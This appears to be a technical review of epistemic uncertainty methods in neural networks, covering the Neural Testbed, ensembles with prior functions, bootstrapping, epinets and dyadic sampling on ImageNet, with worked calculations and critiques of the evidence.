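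Bootstrapping is easier to do without, because larger prior functions can replace it. If we leave the measurements unperturbed in the example, the variance across members is only 1/(n + 1)², but multiplying the variance of w₀ by n + 1 restores the correct value. The right multiplier therefore depends on the amount of data. Dwaracherla and colleagues found a matching pattern on the testbed. Bootstrapping added nothing to prior functions when they tuned the settings for each problem separately, but the ensemble with both did best when they used one setting for all problems.

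Larger prior functions are also a poor substitute when some labels are noisier than others, because no single multiplier suits both kinds. Dwaracherla and colleagues prove this for linear regression. Take a large ensemble that has prior functions but no bootstrapping, and suppose its average prediction is correct. Its expected KL divergence from the exact posterior over the model's coefficients is at least

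½ Σ ln[(1 + Tγ̄) / (1 + Tγᵢ)],

where T is the number of training examples, γᵢ is the signal-to-noise ratio along the i-th direction of the input, and γ̄ is the average of these ratios. The expression is zero if all the ratios are equal. For two directions with ratios of 1 and 9, it rises towards 0.51 nats as T grows, so gathering more data does not remove the error. In a matching experiment on the testbed, they flipped a quarter of the training labels in one class. Bootstrapping then improved the joint score of an ensemble that already had prior functions, without a significant change in its marginal score.

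The researchers also tried prior functions and bootstrapping on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with training sets of 10 to 50,000 images. Prior functions clearly improved joint log loss, most of all on the smaller sets, and hardly affected marginal log loss. Bootstrapping did not help, and in an ensemble of ten it made both scores worse when each member ignored a random half of the images. The results changed after the researchers relabelled a quarter of the images in five of the classes. Prior functions then made almost no difference, while bootstrapping improved the joint score when each member ignored a random 10 or 25 per cent of the images.

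### Joint scores and bandit performance

To test whether joint scores matter for decisions, Osband and colleagues built bandit problems from the random networks. The largest version has 1,000 arms, each described by 50 random numbers, and a random network determines each arm's probability of giving a reward. Because one network governs all the arms, a reward from one arm is also evidence about others. The agent uses Thompson sampling for 50,000 steps, drawing its samples from the method under test. MCMC was too slow to include.

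Across the other six methods, total regret correlated strongly with the joint score on the two-dimensional testbed, but not significantly with the marginal score. This held for arms described by 2, 10 or 50 numbers. Osband and colleagues conclude that better joint predictions lead to better decisions.

The evidence is thinner than that conclusion suggests. The six methods' marginal scores all lie between 0.128 and 0.130, so there was almost no variation to correlate with regret. Their joint scores fall into two clusters. Four methods score close to the plain network, while hypermodels and the ensemble with prior functions have much lower, and therefore better, scores. Both of these methods use prior functions. The researchers repeated the experiment with ten random initialisations but tested no new methods. The results therefore fit a general link between joint scores and regret, but they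 would look much the same if prior functions happened to be good for exploration.

Dwaracherla and colleagues isolated the effects of prior functions and bootstrapping in a simpler bandit with four arms, linear rewards and a different amount of noise for each arm. The ensemble with neither had by far the most regret. Adding prior functions reduced regret a great deal, and bootstrapping reduced it further. This is better evidence of cause and effect, though it concerns these two ingredients rather than the joint score. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* later added the epinet and again found that joint scores tracked performance in decision problems, but the epinet also has a prior function.

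### How far the results carry over

The testbed's design considerably favored some of the methods. The trained networks have the same shape as the networks that generate the labels, and the ensemble with prior functions matched the generating process even more closely. Osband and colleagues drew its prior functions from exactly the distribution that generates the problems, which amounts to giving it the true prior. The hypermodel's prior functions came from a similar distribution, while ordinary ensembles and dropout had none. Part of the gap in joint scores may therefore reflect the value of knowing the true prior, which nobody knows for real data.

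Osband and colleagues tested how much the exact generating network matters by trying seven activation functions (the rule each unit applies to its input) and five widths from 5 to 100 units, without retuning the methods. The methods' joint scores stayed highly correlated across these variations, as did their regret in the bandits. Their marginal scores were sometimes negatively correlated, which is unsurprising when the methods are nearly tied. But every variation was a small random network. The CIFAR-10 results answer the objection better, because the prior functions there were small random image networks with no special connection to the photographs, and they still improved joint predictions on the original labels.

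The researchers chose each method's settings to minimise the marginal KL plus a tenth of the joint KL, so they tuned partly on the score that they then reported. They applied this rule to every method, which makes the poor results of dropout, ordinary ensembles and Bayes by backprop more convincing, since these methods did poorly even with settings chosen partly for the joint score. The good results are less certain to transfer. A developer who tunes only for accuracy or marginal log loss might never find the settings that make prior functions work, because they change either number so little. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that the size of the prior functions only has to be roughly right, which somewhat reduces this concern.

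Two-dimensional inputs also make joint predictions unusually easy to score, which is why Osband and colleagues turned to dyadic sampling for larger ones.

A good joint score also does not prove that a method has approximated the Bayesian posterior well. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (2022) warns that joint log scores do not directly track errors in the distribution over a model's parameters, although *The Neural Testbed* presents its score as an objective measure of approximate inference. Wen and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the joint KL from the posterior predictive converges to the error in the distribution over environments as τ goes to infinity. But with τ = 10, the benchmark measures the quality of predictions about ten labels, and two methods with quite different posteriors could get the same score. This matters less for decisions, which depend on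 the predictions.

### Use by other researchers

Later work has adopted the methods more readily than the benchmark. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* (2025) compares dropout, hypermodels, the epinet, and ensembles with and without prior functions as ways to represent uncertainty. Its ordinary ensemble has 100 networks, each with two hidden layers of 50 units, much like the largest ensemble in the testbed. *Scalable Exploration via Ensemble++* (2024) proposes a rival method and objects that the separate prior networks can make an ensemble very large, and that nobody has proved a regret bound for such ensembles in deep or high-dimensional bandits.

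In *Promises and Pitfalls of the Linearized Laplace in Bayesian Optimization*, Kristiadi, Immer and colleagues (2023) ran the benchmark on the Laplace approximation, which the original comparison left out. This method takes a trained network and places a bell curve around its weights, whose width depends on how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. They used seven two-dimensional problems from the testbed and scaled the KL so that always predicting equal probabilities scores 1. A plain network scored 0.39 and an ensemble 0.38, while two versions of the Laplace approximation scored 0.57 and 0.64. Accuracy was about 0.92 for all four.

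Kristiadi and colleagues had expected the Laplace approximation to do at least as well as the plain network, and they call the results preliminary. They don't state how many labels each score covers, so it is unclear whether the marginal predictions were already poor or only the joint ones were. Another result in the paper seems at odds with the claim that testbed scores predict the quality of decisions. In Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm searches for the minimum of a function by choosing one point at a time to evaluate, the Laplace approximation matched or beat a Gaussian process, the standard model for such searches, on all three test functions. This shows that a method can do badly on the testbed and well at a sequential task of a different kind, but it doesn't directly contradict the claim, because the searches involved regression instead of classification and had no plain network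 or ensemble for comparison.

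## How an epinet works

On the testbed, the best joint predictions came from MCMC and from ensembles with prior functions. Both need many complete sets of weights, which is practical for networks with 50 units per layer but not for large image or language models. The epinet is designed to get joint predictions of similar quality from one conventional network with a small network attached. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues present it as one of a broader class of networks that take an extra input.

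### The epistemic index

A conventional network computes an output f(x) from an input x. An epistemic neural network (ENN) computes f(x, z), where the second input z is called the epistemic index. We draw z at random, independently of x, from a fixed reference distribution, usually a uniform distribution over a finite list or a standard normal distribution over vectors. An ENN consists of the network and this reference distribution.

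For a given z, the network turns its outputs into class probabilities p(y | x, z) in the usual way, with the softmax function, which exponentiates the outputs and divides by their sum. The joint prediction for τ labels is then

P(y₁, …, y_τ) = average over z of [p(y₁ | x₁, z) × … × p(y_τ | x_τ, z)].

Every factor inside the brackets uses the same z. If we drew a new z for each input, the formula would reduce to the product of the marginals.

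An index z that is +1 or −1 with equal probability is enough to represent both coins. For the fair coin, the network gives heads a probability of 0.5 whatever z is, so every pair of flips has probability 0.25. For the fixed coin, it gives heads a probability of 1 when z = +1 (always heads) and 0 when z = −1 (always tails). Averaging over the two values of z reproduces the fixed coin's table.

Most real predictions fall between the coins. Suppose the network gives heads a probability of 0.8 when z = +1 and 0.2 when z = −1. The marginal probability of heads is still 0.5, but the probability of two heads is ½ × (0.64 + 0.04) = 0.34, so a first head raises the probability of a second to 0.68. Observing more flips could bring the prediction close to 0.8 or 0.2 but never beyond, because the uncertainty that remains at a fixed z is aleatoric.

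A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti suggests that building a joint prediction by averaging products loses little generality. If the order of the examples in an endless sequence carries no information, the examples are independent once we know some hidden quantity. The index serves as that quantity.

### Bayesian neural networks as a special case

An ensemble is an ENN whose index z identifies one particle, and f(x, z) is that particle's output. Dropout is also an ENN, and its index specifies which units to switch off.

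The same idea works for any Bayesian neural network (BNN), because the index can supply the randomness for drawing the weights. If a BNN has a single uncertain weight, we draw z from a standard normal distribution, find the fraction of that distribution below z, and pick the weight with the same fraction of the posterior below it. The weight then follows the posterior exactly. With more weights, we repeat this for each one in turn, using its posterior given the weights already chosen. Osband and colleagues use this construction to prove that every BNN has an equivalent ENN. The construction saves no computation, since the index needs one number per weight.

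The reverse does not hold. Their counterexample starts from a base network that can only represent f(x) = θx, a straight line through the origin when x is a single number. The ENN adds a second term:

f(x, z) = θx + bz.

With b = 1 and z = 2, the output is θx + 2, a line that does not pass through the origin. No value of θ in the base network produces such a line, so no distribution over θ can reproduce the ENN.

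This result depends on the choice of base network. If the base network also had an adjustable intercept, a BNN with a normal distribution over the intercept would make the same predictions, so the theorem does not identify a kind of belief that Bayesian methods cannot express. Osband and colleagues also show that attaching a linear epinet to a linear base network amounts to drawing the base network's weights from a normal distribution, which is a BNN. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows that the randomness doesn't have to enter through the base network's weights. A developer can leave those weights alone and put the randomness in a small network beside them.

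BNN researchers usually treat the weights as unknown quantities to infer from data, whereas Osband and colleagues care only about the predictions and attach no meaning to the weights themselves.

### The parts of an epinet

The base network can be any conventional network, including a pretrained one. For each class it outputs one number, which softmax later turns into a probability. The epinet adds two terms to this output:

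f(x, z) = μ(x) + σᴸ(φ(x), z) + σᴾ(φ(x), z).

Here μ(x) is the base network's output, σᴸ is the learnable part of the epinet, and σᴾ is a fixed prior network. The features φ(x) are values from inside the base network, typically its last hidden layer, sometimes together with the raw input. The index z is a vector of D independent standard normal numbers.

The learnable part has the form

σᴸ = mlp([φ(x), z])ᵀ z.

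The mlp is a small ordinary network. It takes the features and the index z joined into one list, and outputs a table with D rows and one column per class. To get the epinet's contribution to a class, we multiply each entry in that class's column by the matching entry of z and add up the results. If the table did not depend on z, the contributions would follow a normal distribution with mean zero over many draws of z. Because the mlp also takes z as input, they can follow other distributions.

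The prior network also takes z but has no trainable weights. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* describes its purpose as creating variation in the output before any training. On the testbed, it consists of D tiny networks p₁, …, p_D with random weights, combined as

σᴾ = α × [z₁p₁(x) + … + z_Dp_D(x)],

where the prior scale α is a number that the developer chooses. Because the same z multiplies these networks at every input, the outputs at different inputs vary together. For one class, the covariance between the prior's outputs at x and x′ is α² × [p₁(x)p₁(x′) + … + p_D(x)p_D(x′)]. Similar inputs produce similar values in the tiny networks, so their outputs rise and fall together as z changes. The untrained model therefore already implies that learning the label of one input would say something about its neighbours.

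Developers also apply a "stop gradient" to the features. Normally, training would adjust the base network's hidden layers to make them more useful to the epinet. The stop gradient prevents this by treating φ(x) as fixed numbers when it passes into the epinet. Osband and colleagues found that this more reliably produced models that did well on new data, but they offer no theory of why. When the two networks train together, the epinet still influences the base network, because the loss depends on the sum of their outputs and μ(x) adjusts to whatever the epinet adds.

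When the pretrained network is frozen, its features never change. If the epinet takes only these features as input, two inputs with identical features get identical predictions for every z, so the epinet cannot represent uncertainty about whether they should be treated alike. Giving the prior network the raw input as well removes this restriction.

On the testbed, the base network has two hidden layers of 50 units, and the index has eight dimensions. The learnable mlp has two hidden layers of 15 units, and each of the eight prior networks has two hidden layers of five. With two-dimensional inputs and two classes, the base network has about 2,800 weights, the mlp 1,400 and the prior networks 460 in total. Together they are about 1.7 times the size of the base network alone. An ensemble of 100 base networks would have about 280,000 weights.

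### Training and prediction

One training step on the testbed goes as follows:

1. Pick 100 training examples at random.
2. Draw eight values of z.
3. Compute the model's output for each of the 800 pairings of an example with a z.
4. Average the log loss of the correct labels over the pairings, and add a weight penalty, λ times the sum of the squared trainable weights.
5. Adjust the weights of the base network and the learnable part to reduce this total.

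The prior network stays as it was. If the base network is pretrained and frozen, the last step adjusts only the learnable part.

To predict the labels of several inputs jointly, we run the base network once on each input and store its output and features. Then we draw many values of z. For each value, we run the epinet on every input, add the stored base outputs, apply softmax, and multiply the probabilities of the given labels. The average of these products is the joint prediction.

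The base network's output and features do not depend on z, so only the epinet has to run again for each new z. An ensemble has to run a full network for every particle. Osband and colleagues used 1,000 values of z for each prediction, and an ensemble of 1,000 large networks would be impractical for most purposes. An agent that uses Thompson sampling needs only one z per decision, because each z selects one candidate model.

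### Joint predictions from a marginal loss

The training loss scores each label separately, under one z at a time, so it is puzzling that training should produce good joint predictions.

Training computes the loss for each value of the index z before averaging, so it penalises predictions that differ between values of z wherever there are labels. Suppose a training input has the label "heads" and z has two equally likely values. If the model gives heads a probability of 0.5 under both, the average loss is 0.69 nats. If it gives 0.9 under one and 0.1 under the other, the averaged prediction is still 0.5, but the average loss is ½ × (0.11 + 2.30), or about 1.20 nats. Without a prior network, training would tend to remove the epinet's dependence on z altogether.

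The prior network prevents this by adding a contribution that changes with z, so the trainable parts have to learn a different correction for each z to fit the labels. As in an ensemble with prior functions, they cancel most of that contribution near the training data but not farther away, where the weight penalty discourages large corrections. The remaining variation across z is the epinet's estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

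So the dependence between labels comes from the design of the prior network and where the training data lies, rather than from examples of labels that go together. After training, joint log loss serves as a test of the model and a guide for choosing its settings.

### An exact result for linear models

Osband and colleagues prove that this kind of training can reproduce exact Bayesian inference in one setting, where the output is a linear function of the input, the prior over its coefficients and the label noise are both Gaussian, and the base network and epinet are linear. As the dimension of the index z grows, the distribution of the model's outputs over z converges to the exact posterior.

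The simplest case is the earlier problem of estimating a number w, where the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1. After three observations y₁, y₂ and y₃ at x = 1, the posterior mean is (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/4 and the posterior variance is 1/4.

At x = 1, the model's output is

f(z) = ζ + zᵀη + zᵀp.

The base network is the single weight ζ, the learnable part is a vector η of D weights, and the prior is a fixed random vector p of length 1. The theorem also uses bootstrapping. Each observation i gets its own fixed random vector cᵢ of length 1, and for each z the training target is yᵢ + zᵀcᵢ instead of yᵢ. Over draws of z, the added term has variance 1, the same as the noise.

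The loss for observation i is the square of (ζ − yᵢ) + zᵀ(η + p − cᵢ). For a standard normal z, the average of (a + zᵀb)² is a² + |b|², where |b| is the length of b. The theorem sets the total weight of the penalty to the noise variance divided by the prior variance, which is 1 here. Training therefore minimises

Σ (ζ − yᵢ)² + ζ² + Σ |η + p − cᵢ|² + |η|².

The first two terms contain only ζ, and they are smallest at ζ = (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/4, the posterior mean. Setting the derivative with respect to η to zero gives 3(η + p) − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃) + η = 0, and therefore

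η + p = (p + c₁ + c₂ + c₃)/4.

The variance of f(z) across z is the squared length of this vector, |p + c₁ + c₂ + c₃|²/16. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular to each other. The squared length of the sum then approaches the sum of the four squared lengths, which is 4, and the variance approaches 4/16 = 1/4, as it should. (The paper's printed solution for the epinet weights has P₀ where it needs σ₀P₀, the prior matrix multiplied by the prior standard deviation. The slip makes no difference when σ₀ = 1.)

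This calculation has the same form as the earlier one for ensembles with prior functions. Each ensemble member drew its own starting value and its own noise for every measurement, but in the epinet a single z supplies them all through its products with p, c₁, c₂ and c₃. Those products are independent only if the vectors are perpendicular, which is why the theorem requires a large index. With one dimension, each vector is +1 or −1, and the four cancel exactly with probability 3/8, leaving no uncertainty. With eight dimensions, the variance across z is right on average, but its standard deviation over random draws of the vectors is about 0.11. With 30 dimensions, this standard deviation falls to about 0.06, still more than a fifth of the correct variance.

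### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not cover the training procedure used in the main experiments, where Osband and colleagues trained epinets on the testbed and on images with the plain log loss and no bootstrapping. Without the vectors cᵢ, the variance in the example after three observations is 1/16 instead of 1/4. As with ensembles, no single prior scale corrects this for every amount of data. Osband and colleagues justify the plain loss for image benchmarks by pointing out that identical images almost always have the same label. This argument fits the testbed less well, because the labels in its noisiest problems are close to coin flips.

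Osband and colleagues call the theorem a sanity check, and even with bootstrapping, its proof relies on features that deep networks lack. In the theorem's setting, the loss has a single minimum, and training is assumed to reach it. A deep network's loss has many minima, and training stops near one of them after sampling a limited number of indices. The theorem also uses a prior network that matches the true prior, whereas a deep network's prior network is a random function chosen for convenience.

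A linear epinet is only approximate when the labels are classes, even if the rest of the model stays linear. Osband and colleagues attached one to a logistic regression with two-dimensional inputs and compared it with MCMC, which should be close to exact on a problem this small. The uncertainty maps were broadly similar but differed significantly in places. A linear epinet can represent only a Gaussian belief about the weights, which is symmetric, whereas binary labels produce a skewed posterior. Osband and colleagues expect nonlinear epinets to do better, but no theorem establishes how much better, so the case for using epinets with deep networks is empirical.

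### The epinet on the Neural Testbed

The epinet's evaluation used a harder version of the testbed than the seven-method comparison did. Inputs have 2, 10 or 100 dimensions, and training sets contain 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 examples per dimension, so the largest has 100,000. Three temperatures and five random networks for each combination bring the total to 180 problems. The joint score covers ten labels and uses dyadic sampling, so it isn't comparable with the earlier scores.

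After tuning, all the methods again had similar marginal scores. The epinet had a much better joint score than an ordinary ensemble of 100 networks, although the whole model was less than twice the size of a single network in the ensemble. Osband and colleagues also think the epinet offers an attractive balance of quality and computation compared with ensembles with prior functions, which do better than ordinary ensembles when data is scarce.

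Ordinary ensembles have no prior functions, so the comparison with them mostly confirms that prior functions matter. The epinet's small size is more interesting, because it suggests that the benefit of prior functions does not require training a separate full network for each sample.

Some of the advantage may come from tuning. For the benchmark methods, Osband and colleagues kept settings that earlier work had tuned on the testbed. For the epinet, they roughly adjusted the weight penalty and the prior scale to the amount of training data and the label noise. A developer with real data knows how many examples there are but usually has to guess the noise level. The prior networks are also smaller versions of the kind of network that generates the testbed's labels, a similarity that wouldn't exist in real problems.

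They then varied one setting at a time on the testbed and kept the others at their defaults:

| Setting | Values tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dimension of the index | 4 to 12 | Larger values improved both scores |
| Hidden layers in the learnable part | 0 to 3 | Little effect |
| Width of those layers | 5 to 50 units | Little effect once wide enough |
| Width of the prior networks | 2 to 50 units | Wider was better, up to a point |
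| Prior scale α | 0.03 to 3 | Smaller values improved the marginal score, but both extremes hurt the joint score |
| Weight penalty | 0 to 2 | Both extremes hurt performance |

The benefit of a larger index agrees with the theorem. The one-dimensional example also shows why the weight penalty needs tuning. Without bootstrapping, if the total weight of the penalty is k, the variance across z after three observations is k²/(3 + k)². With k = 0, the learnable part can cancel the prior, and the variance is zero. With a very large k, the learnable part can hardly move, and the variance stays near 1, as if there had been no data. Setting k = 3 gives the correct variance of 1/4, but the same penalty acts on the base network and shrinks the mean from (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/4, its value at k = 1, to (y₁ + y₂ + y₃)/6. Keeping k = 1 and doubling the prior scale corrects the variance without changing the mean.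 The two settings can partly substitute for each other, but researchers can't determine how far by varying only one at a time.

### What the prior scale implies

A person chooses the prior scale, which largely determines the model's epistemic uncertainty where it has no data. This complicates Osband and colleagues' statement that epinets let models "know what they do not know".

In an untrained epinet with two classes, the log-odds of the first class (the difference between the two outputs) vary with z around zero for a given input, so the marginal prediction is 50 per cent. If the log-odds are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the joint prediction gives a probability of about 51 per cent that two labels for this input agree, close to the 50 per cent for two tosses of a fair coin. Multiplying the prior scale by ten raises the standard deviation to 3 and the probability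 of agreement to about 77 per cent. The second model expresses far more epistemic uncertainty, even though neither model has seen any data and their marginal predictions are identical.

An epinet needs a prior, as every Bayesian method does, and the linear theorem holds only because the prior network has the correct variance. If the prior network correctly represents how unpredictable the labels were initially, the epinet's uncertainty is roughly what remains after training on the data. The training data can reduce the initial uncertainty, but the training loss has no term that would correct a wrong prior.

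A developer can correct the prior scale by choosing the value with the best joint log loss on held-out data. Marginal log loss would be a poor guide, because smaller prior scales improved it on the testbed even where they made joint log loss worse. Tuning on marginal log loss could therefore make the model's estimate of epistemic uncertainty too low. Held-out data can check the scale only for inputs like those in the held-out set. There are no labels to check it against far from any data, where the prior has the most influence on the output.

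A wrong scale α matters more for some uses than for others. In the linear example without bootstrapping, the spread across z at every input is proportional to α, so changing α doesn't change the ranking of inputs by uncertainty. A system that only picks the most uncertain examples for labelling would therefore make the same choices. This should hold only approximately for nonlinear classifiers. Thompson sampling, by contrast, depends on the size of the spread. If α is too small, the agent may settle too early on an arm that looks good, and if α is too large, it keeps trying arms it has good reason to abandon.

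## ImageNet: epinets against large ensembles, on ordinary and shifted images

The epinet is meant for networks too large to train many times, and the Neural Testbed contains no such network. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband and colleagues therefore also tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They attached epinets to pretrained image classifiers and compared them with ensembles of up to 100 classifiers. To do this, they had to choose a way to score joint predictions about photographs, and how much the results mean depends heavily on that choice.

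### Why random photographs make a poor test

A joint prediction can improve on the product of its marginals only if one label carries information about another. The label of one dog photograph might change the prediction for a photograph of a similar dog, but not for a photograph of a bridge. If we draw ten photographs from 1,000 equally common classes, the chance that at least two share a class is only 4.4 per cent. The ten labels are therefore close to independent, and even an ideal joint predictor would score barely better than a model that multiplies its marginals.

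Osband and colleagues analyse this problem in *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* with a large bag of coins. Each coin has its own unknown probability of heads, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. If we make ten flips, each with a coin drawn at random, we will probably never flip the same coin twice, so treating the flips as independent adds almost no loss. They prove that the extra loss is at most of order τ³/M for τ flips and M coins.

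An obvious remedy is to flip a single coin ten times. But then a model that ignores which coin it is predicting, and assumes that all coins share one unknown bias, gets a perfect score. Using two coins exposes both faults. These are the expected log losses for ten flips, in nats:

| Prediction | Ten coins, one flip each | One coin, ten flips | Two coins, five flips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 6.93 | 5.85 | 6.19 |
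| Treats all flips as independent | 6.93 | 6.93 | 6.93 |
| Assumes all coins share one bias | 7.45 | 5.85 | 6.76 |

Only in the last column does the exact prediction beat both of the others.

Dyadic sampling applies the same idea to images. We pick two images at random, then fill a batch of ten by choosing one of the two with equal probability each time. The model's score is its joint log loss on the ten labels, averaged over many batches. For ImageNet, the researchers divided the test images into pairs and made one batch from each pair.

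Dyadic batches work well on synthetic problems. In logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) with five or more input dimensions, dyadic batches of ten produced a twofold difference in score between an exact predictor and one that always gives 50 per cent, while even batches of 10,000 random inputs did not. The researchers also scored seven methods on ten small real datasets, ranging from flower measurements to CIFAR-10. The methods' marginal scores did not differ significantly, but their dyadic scores did, and correlated at 0.94 with their testbed scores. *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling* later adopted dyadic batches of ten.

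For some models, testing predictions on two images at a time is enough. In a Gaussian process, the means and covariances determine the whole distribution, so a model that is right about every pair of inputs is right about every larger set. This does not hold in general, and Osband and colleagues call dyadic sampling a heuristic. They concede that one can design a model that does very well on dyadic batches and very badly on large random ones.

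### The ImageNet experiment

The base networks were ResNets, a standard design for image classifiers at the time. Osband and colleagues proceeded as follows:

1. They trained ResNets with 50, 101, 152 and 200 layers for 90 passes over the training images.
2. They froze each ResNet and attached an epinet with a 30-dimensional index. Its learnable part had one hidden layer of 50 units and took the ResNet's last hidden layer as input. The fixed prior combined a second random network of the same shape with 30 small image networks that took the photograph itself.
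3. They trained the epinet for nine passes, using five values of z at each step.
4. They made predictions by averaging over 1,000 values of z.
5. For comparison, they trained 100 ResNet-50s from different starting weights and formed ensembles of 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.

Adding an epinet hardly changed a ResNet's classification error or marginal log loss. A larger ResNet improved both, and did so more efficiently than an ensemble of small ones. On joint log loss, however, a ResNet-50 with an epinet beat the ensemble of 100, although the whole model had fewer weights than two members of the ensemble. Osband and colleagues describe the epinet's margin over the other models as enormous, but they plotted the losses without stating their values, so readers can only estimate the margin from the plot.

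Experiments on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, showed the same pattern. These experiments used base networks with 18 to 110 layers, a 20-dimensional index, and ensembles of up to 100 ResNet-18s.

The researchers also compared the epinet with four methods that need only one trained network. They tuned each for joint log loss while keeping its marginal log loss no worse than the published value.

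| Method | How it works | Result on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Switches off random units at prediction time | Noticeably better joint log loss than a plain ResNet, but worse than an ensemble with the same prediction cost |
| MIMO | Trains several subnetworks inside one network | Better marginals, with no further gain in joint predictions |
| SNGP | Replaces the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process | Worse joint log loss than an ensemble of ten, and lower accuracy than the other methods |
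| Heteroscedastic loss | Adds random noise to the outputs, in amounts that depend on the image | Joint log loss close to that of the ensemble of 100 |

The epinet beat all four, but the heteroscedastic method's good joint score is surprising, because the method was designed to model label noise, which is aleatoric. Osband and colleagues note that its formula is a particular form of epinet and leave the connection to future work. Such noise represents aleatoric uncertainty if we redraw it for every label, but epistemic uncertainty if we keep it fixed for the whole batch, as we do with an epistemic index. The method's good score suggests that the evaluation kept the noise fixed.

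The ImageNet comparison did not include an ensemble with prior functions, so, as on the testbed, some of the epinet's lead may come from its prior network. The experiment shows that an epinet needs much less compute than an ordinary ensemble to reach a low joint log loss, but not how much of the benefit comes from the epinet's architecture.

### What the epinet costs

The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, so the learnable part of the epinet has about 1.6 million weights, compared with about 25 million in the ResNet-50 itself. Nearly all of these learnable weights connect the epinet's 50 hidden units to its 30,000 outputs, one for each combination of an index dimension and a class. The epinet trained for a tenth as many passes through the data as its base network, which was already available, while the full ensemble needed 100 separate training runs of 90 passes each.

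Prediction takes more computation than the number of weights suggests, because the epinet has to run once for each z. According to Osband and colleagues, 1,000 runs account for less than half of the model's total computation. The whole model could therefore need nearly twice as much computation as its base network, which fits poorly with their conclusion that it needs only slightly more than one ensemble member. It still needs far less than 100 networks would. Modern hardware can do many of the epinet's runs in parallel, so the extra computation doesn't always take extra time.

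A developer can save computation by drawing fewer values of z. Even a small number improved joint log loss over the plain ResNet, though the loss was still falling beyond 1,000. It kept falling partly because averaging over a limited sample makes the log loss too high on average. A sample that underestimates the probability of the right labels raises the loss by more than an equal overestimate lowers it.

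The epinet on ResNet-50 was also sensitive to some design choices. A larger index improved joint log loss without necessarily improving the marginal scores. Large prior scales quickly made results worse, although a scale of 1 worked without tuning. A second hidden layer in the learnable part made both losses worse, though the researchers think more tuning might fix this. Changing the number of z values per training step made little difference.

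### One label per photograph

Each photograph in ImageNet has one recorded label, so dyadic sampling gives all its copies in a batch the same label. The method doesn't have this weakness with coins, which can land differently on each flip, or on the testbed, where the random network generates a new label each time an input is repeated. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that their scores on real data treat the labels as deterministic. They consider this reasonable because a plain network is highly accurate on new examples from the datasets they used, which would be impossible if the labels were largely random.

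The following calculation, which is not from any of these papers, shows how much a model can gain from this alone. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.8 to the correct class of each of two photographs. If it multiplies its marginals, its loss on ten labels is 10 × 0.223 = 2.23 nats.

A second model has the same marginals, but each value of z gives probability 1 to a single label for each photograph. For either photograph, that label is right for 80 per cent of the values of z, independently of the other photograph. All ten labels are then right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, for a loss of 0.45 nats. The second model only adds the rule that copies of a photograph have the same label, and has no more information about what either photograph shows.

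Multiplying the marginals always gives a joint log loss of ten times the average marginal log loss, while this one-label model's joint log loss is almost exactly twice the average. Any classifier could therefore cut its joint log loss by a factor of five without further training. Two random photographs carry little information about each other, so even an ideal predictor with the same marginals would do only slightly better than the one-label model. A one-label version of the plain ResNet would have been a useful baseline for the ImageNet experiment, because it would have shown how much of the epinet's lead the one-label rule could explain.

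The rule is true of ImageNet and has some practical value, since a system without it might pay for a second label for a photograph that is already labelled. But exploration and active learning depend mostly on what one label implies about *other* inputs. The one-label model would be useless for both, because it never changes its prediction for one photograph after observing the label of another.

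The rule would also be wrong for an ambiguous image. Suppose the test set records one person's answer for the drawing that half of all people call a rabbit and half a duck. A model that correctly predicts an even split has a loss of 5 × 0.69 = 3.47 nats on five copies of the drawing, while a model that wrongly treats it like the fixed coin has a loss of only 0.69. With one label per input, dyadic sampling therefore favors models that treat all uncertainty as epistemic, and it cannot show whether a model distinguishes ambiguity from lack of data. The testbed can show this because it draws a new label each time an input is repeated.

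### Cropping and sharpening

Osband and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They admit that one could design a "cheating" agent that exploits the repeated images, but they regard the score as a basic test that any good model should pass. To check whether the repetition affected their results, they randomly cropped and flipped every copy, so that no two images in a batch were identical, and kept the original labels. Joint log losses rose overall, but the epinet remained far ahead of the ResNets and the ensembles.

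This rules out any trick that needs identical pixels, but it is weaker evidence against the one-label rule, because the cropped copies still share a label. A model whose internal features change little under cropping can apply the rule much as before. A harder test would use different photographs of similar objects, so that a model would have to carry information from one to the other.

Another finding suggests that the score rewards a model for settling on one label. After training, one can apply a temperature to the network's outputs, as the testbed does to set its label noise. A temperature below 1 puts more of each prediction's probability on the most likely class. This improved the epinet's results on ImageNet, especially its joint log loss.

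A small example shows why the effect is so much larger on the joint score. Suppose there are two classes and five equally likely values of z. Four of these give the right class a probability of 0.9, and the fifth gives it 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 changes these probabilities to 0.988 and 0.012. The losses change as follows:

| | Before sharpening | After sharpening |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal log loss | 0.30 | 0.23 |
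| Joint log loss, five copies of one image | 0.75 | 0.28 |

Each z still favours the same class as before, so the model's ability to recognise the image is unchanged.

Sharpening converts aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, because it makes a model's beliefs less like those about the fair coin and more like those about the fixed coin. *JUCAL* calibrates the two separately.

Sharpening probably doesn't explain all of the epinet's lead. The researchers also applied it to the ensembles on ImageNet, and they did not tune temperature on the CIFAR datasets, where the epinet also beat large ensembles.

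### Other ways to score joint predictions

Two other groups have proposed tests that depend more on information passing between different inputs. The cross-normalised score of Wang and colleagues gives every model the same means and variances. It also uses batches of five different inputs whose outputs are strongly correlated according to a reference model, whereas dyadic sampling repeats inputs. Each model in the comparison takes a turn as the reference, so the choice doesn't favour any of them.

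They validated the score on synthetic data, where the true correlations are known. They also tested the models on a task in which a model picks training points to improve predictions at known test locations. Performance on that task correlated at 0.76 with the accuracy of the models' correlation estimates, and the cross-normalised score agreed well with both.

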